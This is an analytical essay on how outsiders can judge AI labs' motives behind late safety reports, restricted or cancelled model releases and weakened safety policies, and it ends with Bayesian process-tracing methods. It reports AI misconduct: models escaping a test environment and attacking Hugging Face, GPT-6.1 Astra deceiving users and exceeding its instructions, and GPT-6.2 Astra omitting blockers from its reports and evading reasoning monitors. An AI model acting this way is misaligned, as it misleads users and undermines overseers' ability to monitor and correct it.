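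Politics might also explain why several companies fell short of their promises at around the same time. They had made some of those promises to the Biden administration, and by April 2025 the Trump administration had withdrawn Biden's executive order on AI and signalled that it would regulate lightly. Companies may have expected less trouble for breaking a promise. If so, reports should have become less detailed even for models that nobody was in a hurry to launch. But Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had also grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. If politics and competition changed together, we can't separate their effects using these few cases.

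### When the law requires a report

Bankston said in April 2025 that lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that companies couldn't shirk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can choose much of what its framework promises, but if it promises a risk assessment for each model, omitting one may be illegal.

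New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In the EU, companies can voluntarily sign a code of practice as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. A full report may therefore exist even if the public can't read it.

These laws change what outsiders can infer from a report. Suppose that before the law, labs that were keen to disclose their risks published a report at 90 of every 100 launches, and reluctant labs at 30. Reports were three times as common among the keen labs. If the law raises the figures to 99 and 90, almost all labs publish, so a report is weak evidence of which kind of lab wrote it. Missing reports also become much rarer. They are harder to explain by ordinary reluctance, and it is more likely that the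 lab's procedures broke down or that it decided to defy the law.

A lab can still show willingness by publishing more than the law demands. How much more depends partly on how detailed California requires the frameworks to be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists this among the state's open choices. If officials accept vague documents, a reluctant lab can comply with a few pages of generalities, so the quality of a report will remain a useful signal of willingness.

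The law may not deter a lab in a great hurry. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would cost less than a day's delay, though a company that was caught could lose more than the fine through lawsuits and damaged trust.

### The missing risk tiers

A dispute over OpenAI soon tested how to interpret an omission under the new law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices met the California law and the EU code, and it also kept its older Preparedness Framework. In the new framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused it of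 publishing no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law.

OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so a wish to hide bad news doesn't explain the omission well, at least for cyberattacks. But the framework has no rating for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so the public got no rating of that risk, even after the escape from a test environment in July.

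Hurry is a good explanation for the missing tiers only if OpenAI had not finished the assessments, because publishing a number from one to three takes almost no time. A single missed handover is also unlikely, since the tiers were missing from three releases in a row. The people who wrote the new framework and the people who wrote the safety reports may never have agreed on who would assign the tiers. OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded that the company didn't have to publish them. Or the company may have decided to ignore its own rule. OpenAI's statement that the new framework "explains" how its practices fit the law gives some support to the legal explanation, but Forlini found the reason for the omission unclear.

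California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The suit isn't about shortened tests or late safety reports, but it could reveal internal records of how OpenAI planned its tests, which no safety report contains.

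### Reports in late 2026

Both companies now publish some safety findings earlier than they did in these cases. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and its list gives the same date for the latest version of that model's report, so the report must have been available at launch. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published before launching Astra, gives the model's "Critical" rating and the safeguards OpenAI required for release. Legal duties, earlier criticism or better organisation could each have produced this change, so outsiders can't attribute it to goodwill alone, any more than they could attribute the earlier delays to racing alone.

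The length of testing before launch has become even harder to measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety work that begins during a model's development, continues while the company's own staff use it and goes on after the public launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that labs should have to document safety before they continue certain large training runs. It describes full "safety cases", structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as something to aim for. If labs adopt this idea, a safety report could be late long before there is a launch to compare it with.

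Outside assessors may help establish when a lab tested a model and the reasons for that timing. In November OpenAI began working with four organisations, including METR, as "embedded" assessors who work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for their discussions with employees and for what they publish. If their agreements with OpenAI allow it, the assessors could ask employees when tests began and whether anyone wanted more time.

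Labs also revise their reports long after launch. In April 2026, a year after releasing o3, OpenAI added a section on how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning to the o3 report. The web version wrongly gives its publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out. Anyone who wants to know what a lab disclosed at launch needs the version from that day.

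## Does the same problem arise when a lab delays or restricts a model?

A lab that holds a model back may be putting safety ahead of sales, but it may also lack the computers to run the model, want the attention that a supposedly dangerous product attracts, or expect customers to dislike it. Outsiders had difficulty telling these reasons apart in 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI slowed its work on a model called Astra in August, then cancelled Astra's successor in September.

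### When is caution convincing?

A costly signal is an act that a lab with a different motive would not have paid for. Suppose any lab would win goodwill worth $50 million by holding a model back for a month. One lab wants only the goodwill. Another also believes the delay would prevent harm, and would pay a further $200 million for that. If the delay costs $30 million in lost sales, both labs hold the model back, so outsiders learn nothing about their motives. If it costs $100 million, only the lab that fears harm holds the model back. If it costs $300 million, neither does, so a launch doesn't prove that a lab is indifferent to harm.

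The relevant factor is how much the lab actually loses by withholding a model. A lab with too few computers to serve the model loses little. Outsiders can see that a lab held a model back, but they usually have to guess how much it lost.

### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

Anthropic explained on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it was restricting access to Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Attackers could use the model to find such flaws too, so Anthropic gave it only to 11 partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It hoped to release similar models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

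Sceptics suspected that Anthropic simply couldn't handle the demand. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that this accusation had grown louder by May, and that Anthropic said safety was its only motive. But Anthropic did lack capacity. *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* (Parekh) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said growth had overwhelmed the company and increased its need for computing power. Anthropic had just agreed to use the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis.

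The best evidence for this explanation is a draft blog post that Anthropic made public by accident. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reports that in the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote the draft before the sceptics made their accusation, so it was not a reply to them.

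Others suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI promoted GPT-2 while withholding it as too dangerous. The article accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified, but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. It adds that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting as long as its model outperformed its competitors'.

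### What the June release revealed

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The technology news site TechSpot reported that Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of security specialists, infrastructure providers and biologists. Fable has extra limits and sends many requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125.

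The release date doesn't help to separate the explanations, because both obstacles to release had shrunk by June. A 60% price cut suggests that Anthropic had found a cheaper way to serve the model, or at least had more computers to serve it with. It had also built the safeguards that it said in April it needed.

The split between Fable and Mythos 5 is more informative. If the two versions cost about the same to run, a shortage of computers can't explain why anyone could buy one while only chosen organisations could buy the other. Danger can explain it, because the versions differ mainly in what they will help people do. Publicity is a weaker explanation, because the restriction outlasted the news. In October Anthropic was still sorting security professionals into three levels of access. But it was also coordinating the rollout with US government agencies, so by then it may have been worried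 about the government's reaction as well as attackers.

None of this proves that safety was decisive in April. The draft suggests that the expense alone would have delayed a general release, and the treatment of Mythos 5 suggests that the danger alone would have too. The delay may therefore be another case of overdetermination, in which each reason was sufficient without the other. Anthropic's denial could truthfully describe its leaders' reasoning even if the public would have had to wait anyway.

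A shortage also doesn't explain how Anthropic chose its customers. It could have rationed Mythos Preview by charging more or by capping each customer's use. Instead it chose organisations whose software many other people depend on. That choice fits the safety explanation, although several of those organisations are also large companies that any lab would want as customers.

### Was the danger real?

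Outside tests make it unlikely that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the danger. If it had, publicity would be the obvious explanation for its decision. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended one.

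Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that Anthropic had described together. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its improvement at finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations jumped in April and May, but companies were also spending much more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

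The danger Anthropic described was therefore real, though the company may have overstated one part of it. Publicity could still have been a motive, since companies can advertise true claims too.

### What caution cost Anthropic

Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Its sales were running at $19 billion a year by the end of February, so the credits came to less than two days' revenue, and they probably cost Anthropic less than their face value to provide. A lab that wanted only publicity might have willingly spent as much. The sales Anthropic gave up are harder to estimate, but they may have been small, because computers serving Mythos Preview could not also serve customers who were already complaining about reliability.

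The limits on Fable are a somewhat better signal. Anthropic tuned them to block too much, so some customers with harmless questions get answers from an older model. A company that cared only about this month's sales would have made them looser. But Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the arrangement "the best product choice", and the limits let the company start selling the model to the public.

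Soon after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and objected to the order. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a Stratechery essay, asks why a company that feared its own model would release it, or fight a government restricting it. Perhaps Anthropic thought this particular danger was small. It said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

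Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and that they also happen to suit its business. At launch, for example, Fable was designed to secretly give weaker help to anyone developing advanced language models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with poorer safeguards, but the rule would also hinder its competitors. Anthropic soon switched to openly transferring these users to an older model, which made the policy more transparent but left the motive just as unclear.

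### OpenAI's August slowdown

OpenAI's case began in July, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The company then made several decisions that looked cautious, with launches in between.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
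| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. The work produced measurable results. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to break into nearby systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's safety framework also called for stronger safeguards at the "critical" level, so the company was following a rule it had written before it knew what Astra could do.

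Other motives could produce much the same slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, wrote that "safety is the product", arguing that OpenAI won't last long if it sells unreliable models. TechSpot raised the possibility of a political motive, since Senator Bernie Sanders had published a threat of Senate action against the labs on 10 August, before the announcement of 18 August. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported the delay to Astra three days before Sanders' threat, so the threat can't have caused that delay. It may still have affected how much OpenAI said about the training pause, or how long it held back the large run.

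Competitive racing fits the slowdown least well. OpenAI acted without assurance that its main rival would do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said just days before the August announcement that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. A lab that put staying ahead above everything else would probably not have stopped. But the launch came less than four weeks after the news of the delay. OpenAI then advertised GPT-6 Astra as better than Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If its managers already expected the model to be better, they may have thought they could spare a few weeks.

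OpenAI said it had paid a "great cost", without giving a figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports outside experts' estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions OpenAI plans to spend on computing, though it excludes the cost of the delays. OpenAI also continued working on products for customers during the pause, which protected its current income.

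The new monitoring is a stronger signal than the pause, because a lab that wanted only good headlines could announce a pause and skip the expense of monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. That would add about $20 million to every $100 million of monitored work for as long as the rule lasts. However, OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing attack by its own models, and even a purely commercial company might pay a lot to avoid another.

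### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, according to Ray (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Gangwar (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that a model handles without human help.

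Such faults reduce the product's value most on those tasks. Suppose a model finishes a job that would take an employee four hours. If the customer can trust its report, the model saves nearly all of that time. If it sometimes lies about what it did, the customer has to check everything, which might take three hours and so save only one. A less capable but honest model that saved two hours would be a better buy. A model that exceeds its instructions might also delete a customer's files or send messages that nobody approved.

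Someone at OpenAI who cared only about customers would therefore have had good reason to cancel the model, as would someone who cared only about public safety. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision but doesn't reveal its motive, because a carmaker would keep that car off the road whether it wanted to protect pedestrians, keep its customers or avoid lawsuits.

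Mythos Preview was different because its hacking skill mainly endangered people who weren't buying it, and some customers would have paid extra for that skill. Anthropic therefore had an ordinary product reason to sell the model, at least until a serious attack damaged the company's reputation, and a safety reason to hold it back. The restriction on Mythos is therefore a better test of motive than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

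Money could have been a reason for or against the cancellation. OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion that month. An impressive launch might have pleased investors, but a model that lied to customers or broke into their accounts would have alarmed them.

OpenAI may also have lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it seemed to. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so customers who wanted OpenAI's best model could still buy a new one. OpenAI also kept other models in the 6.1 series. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) shows that GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale before GPT-6.2 launched in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra. The training may have been fairly quick too, since one commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, concluded that OpenAI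 could do most of it within a week. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on the planned day in October. OpenAI gave up some sales and prestige, but a lab that cared only about its products might have accepted the same loss.

### Did OpenAI keep to the same standard?

OpenAI's next release could show how firm its standard was. GPT-6.2 Astra was 20% cheaper to use than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher on professional tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether a model acts as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed the first of these faults in a section of its *GPT-6.2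 System Card* (2026) called "Blocker Deception".

Leaving out an obstacle resembles the dishonesty that Jain complained about. OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both models and found GPT-6.1 Astra much worse, or it may have relaxed the standard as the end of the year approached and revenue fell behind its targets. Outsiders could tell by comparing the two models' results on the same tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra did clearly worse on deception and on staying within its instructions, OpenAI probably kept the same standard. If the results were close, OpenAI would have to explain why it released one model and cancelled the other. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but told the Science Media Centre that people need a way to determine how companies make such decisions.

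### What employees can see

People inside the labs know much more about these models than outsiders do, but they also have to guess at their leaders' motives. In November, Yicai recounted an Axios report on employees' doubts about releasing the strongest models. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that insiders disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problem, and that some wanted to stop training new models.

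Employees can agree about the danger because they see the same test results, but those results don't show what an executive will do when a safe choice becomes expensive. Several employees complained that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is different from the fear that leaders would put profit first. An executive who understands the danger might release a model because of financial pressure or greed, while one who sincerely thinks it is safe might release the same model because of mistaken product reasoning.

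Both companies replied that safety might slow them down, which addressed their conduct more than their motives. Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", which is the right test. The pretraining delay the spokesperson mentioned may be a better signal than a cancelled launch, because outsiders would not normally notice a delay so early in development, and a lab gets little publicity from one unless it chooses to talk about it. But outsiders could judge the delay only if Anthropic disclosed how long it lasted and what it cost.

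Employees at both companies have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use only. This would look like the most cautious choice, and it would keep the models away from criminals. It would also stop rivals from training their own models on the models' answers, and only the lab could use its best model for research.

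## How much does a company's own explanation prove?

Labs usually explain decisions like these in public. An explanation is evidence of a motive only if a lab with some other motive would have been less likely to give it. A lab's statement that it takes safety seriously therefore proves almost nothing, because every lab would say it.

A statement, like a delay, is more convincing if it harms the lab's own interests. If a lab told investors that it had launched early because it was short of cash, they might demand better terms, so it probably wouldn't say this unless it were true. Anthropic's statement that safety alone kept Mythos Preview from the public is less convincing because making it did the company no harm. As with a lab's rules, reasons written down before a decision are better evidence than reasons given afterwards. Leaks and court documents are useful mainly because they contain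 these earlier records.

Some explanations can be checked. A lab's test logs would show whether it tested for three weeks, but not whether its managers sincerely thought three weeks was enough. Still, a claim about motive often implies behavior that others can observe. For example, a lab that says it hurried because an update was small should take longer over large updates.

Agreement between people with different interests is useful evidence too, but apparent rivals may share an interest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Their companies compete, but both men can use this argument to excuse their own company for not slowing down.

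### "Our rivals would go ahead anyway"

A company that says its rivals would go ahead anyway admits that competition affects its safety decisions, which many companies would rather deny. But this explanation also excuses the company by putting part of the blame on others. A lab that needed revenue would find it much easier to give this explanation in public than to say "we need the revenue". Even if rivals would go ahead, that may not be why the lab did.

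The company's explanation is also incomplete as an argument. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three labs add 1, 2 and 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 5. If the most careful lab pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls to 4. If the rivals take over its customers and researchers and each adds 2.5 points, the total stays at 5. If each adds 3 points, perhaps because nobody is left to set an example, the total rises to 6.

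The rivals go ahead in all three cases, but the pause makes things worse in only one. To show that it is in that case, the lab would have to show how its rivals would respond and that it is more careful than they are. In Gan's model, the rivals partly match the lab's slowdown.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework. It had previously committed to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were not ready for what its models could do. It dropped the commitment to do this alone in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which distinguishes between safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

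Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so its reason was a forecast about rivals that outsiders can't check against anything the rivals had done.

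CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces a longer version of his remarks, in which Kaplan said a company that stopped would probably "lose relevance as an innovator". Such a company would lose customers as well as influence over safety, so the remark could express a commercial fear, a public-spirited one or both.

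Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the policy. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that Washington had turned against regulation, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. On that last point it cited the think tank RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

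Outside experts can check much of this, but it doesn't fully explain the change. Weak evidence of danger makes it hard to persuade other companies to stop, but it doesn't obviously give Anthropic a reason to loosen its own rule. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous can also be a reason for caution, and Anthropic had added safeguards when it didn't know.

### Money and the Pentagon

Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so it was not short of cash. But investors who pay that much expect growth, and the old policy threatened that growth. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewriting, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause,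 possibly for years, or an equally drastic shift of effort into security.

A pause of that length would have cost far more than any of the delays Anthropic or OpenAI accepted later in 2026. Financial pressure is therefore a plausible motive even for a company that had just raised $30 billion, although the timing alone doesn't show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic has since told buyers of its shares the same thing. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown in frontier AI development. Because companies can be punished for misleading investors, the filing is more credible as a statement of what Anthropic plans to do. But most investors would welcome that plan, so the filing is weak evidence of why Anthropic adopted it.

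The change also came during a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the two sides had been negotiating for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In the week of the new policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract and effectively blacklist the company.

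Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the policy change had nothing to do with its talks with the Pentagon. A denial alone proves little, but this one fits the events. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used Claude, and a pledge about pausing development didn't prevent that use. Anthropic also kept refusing, and on 27 February President Trump announced that the government would cancel the contract, as *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* recounts. If Anthropic had dropped its pledge to please the Pentagon, it would probably have granted what the Pentagon was asking for.

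The refusal shows that Anthropic would give up some money for a principle. The contract was worth only about four days' revenue at the time, though the blacklisting could have cost much more. A pause of a year or longer would be a much harder test.

### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky's account differs from the official one. He attributed the change mainly to design flaws in the old policy and wrote that the lack of regulation was nothing new. He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

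This is the most revealing of Anthropic's explanations, because Karnofsky admits that the prospect of harm to the company weighed on the people judging risk, which a company would not normally want to publicise. However, the admission also supports his case for scrapping the old thresholds, so it went against his interests less than it might seem.

His account of the timing has some support. Karnofsky wrote that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Drake Thomas, another employee, recalled early discussions in January 2025 and said drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months before release. If so, the idea came before both the funding round and Hegseth's threat. Either could still have affected when the board approved the change, which Mowshowitz learned it had done only "very recently".

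Karnofsky had also argued before he joined Anthropic that such policies should contain escape clauses, in case less careful developers rushed ahead. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent about this. Because Habryka strongly criticised the change, his agreement is better evidence than a colleague's would be. In his earlier *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties don't refute his arguments, but they are a reason to look for support from people without them.

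Other employees had described the old policy differently. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, but was right to admit this early. Under the previous version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz reads the new version as letting Anthropic cross such a threshold first. If he is right, the new policy does more than let Anthropic respond to rivals. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

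The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes labs as weakening their commitments while profit incentives grow. Both trends may be real, but competition and political hostility to regulation grew over the same period.

Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative about it but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. But they argued that if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and that it seemed to be doing less than its own reasoning called for.

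Their argument suggests a way to test the motive. A lab that would stop if its rivals had to stop should want such rules more than a lab that was using its rivals as an excuse. CP24 mentions that Anthropic had given $20 million, less than half a day's revenue, to a political group that supports AI safeguards. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Both steps fit the company's explanation, but publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, and a leading company might also gain from a law that slowed its competitors.

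In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delay development as needed if it had, or would soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Anthropic itself decides whether its rivals are that far behind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for such a speed-up, based on what it expected from future models. But OpenAI was by then selling models that it advertised as better than Anthropic's, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find.

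### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

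The clause makes racing a declared reason that outsiders can partly check. OpenAI wrote it before it had a specific decision to defend. If OpenAI invoked it, outsiders could check whether the rival had really released such a system, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had only forecast the release. They would still have to rely on OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk. The clause also covers only safeguards, so it wouldn't require OpenAI to announce that it had shortened its tests to beat a rival's launch.

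Anthropic has similar conditions. If it goes ahead despite high risk partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its trust must both approve.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked its clause. In August 2026 it did the opposite, adding safeguards before it released Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary review without any announcement, so an absence of public acknowledgements would be only weak evidence that rivals had made no difference.

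| Statement | What it establishes about motive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company expected rivals to affect its future decisions | Whether it feared for safety, revenue or both |
| Kaplan's remark | A senior executive openly counted rivals as a reason | Whether Anthropic would have kept its pledge if it had been far ahead |
| Anthropic's other reasons | The old rule had practical problems | Whether these would have mattered if a pause had been cheap |
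| Karnofsky's post | Possible harm to the company put pressure on its risk assessments | How much this counted with the people who approved the change |
| OpenAI's clause | OpenAI foresaw that a rival might lead it to lower its safeguards | Whether a rival ever has |

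## How can weak signals be combined?

A company's own explanation, a launch date or a late report rarely settles why the company launched a model when it did. An outsider usually has several weak signs that support different explanations. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, offers a way to combine them, provided the analyst doesn't count the same sign twice.

### Bayes' rule with several explanations

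The analyst lists the possible explanations and gives each one a prior, which is its probability before the new evidence. The base rate, how often something happens in general, is a sensible place to start. The analyst then asks how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true. This number is called the likelihood. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and dividing each result by the total, gives new probabilities that again add up to 100%:

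new probability = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

A lab's statement that it takes safety seriously has a likelihood of perhaps 0.95 under every explanation. Multiplying every prior by 0.95 and dividing by the total leaves the priors unchanged. The same is true if the likelihood is 0.02 under every explanation, so even very surprising evidence can be useless for telling the explanations apart. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) advises analysts in this position to look for evidence that discriminates between them.

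With only two explanations, the analyst can use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. If a fact has a probability of 0.6 under competitive racing and 0.3 under financial pressure, the ratio is 2, and even odds become two to one in favour of racing.

How strongly a fact supports an explanation depends on which rival explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had challenged the opposition over inequality during an election campaign. Government informants said that their coalition had considered ending the subsidy several times before, but had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman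 judged this evidence about a thousand times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than if Chile's cooperative institutions had produced the agreement, because those institutions had not changed. But they judged it only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under the explanation that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

### Hoops, smoking guns and straws in the wind

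Political scientists call the close study of evidence from a single case process tracing. They commonly sort the evidence into a few kinds of test, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. Failing a hoop test, for example by having had no possible weapon, rules a suspect out, but passing it doesn't show guilt. A smoking gun is strong evidence against whoever is holding it, but a suspect without one may still be guilty. A straw in the wind shifts the odds only a little. In the story, the guard dog did nothing in the night, which suggests it knew whoever took the horse.

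Each test compares two likelihoods. The table applies the tests, with made-up numbers, to the claim that a lab launched early to beat a rival. A likelihood ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

| Test | Example | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Managers knew of the rival's plans before they set the date | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
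| Smoking gun | A manager's message moves the launch forward "to get out before them" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.8 |
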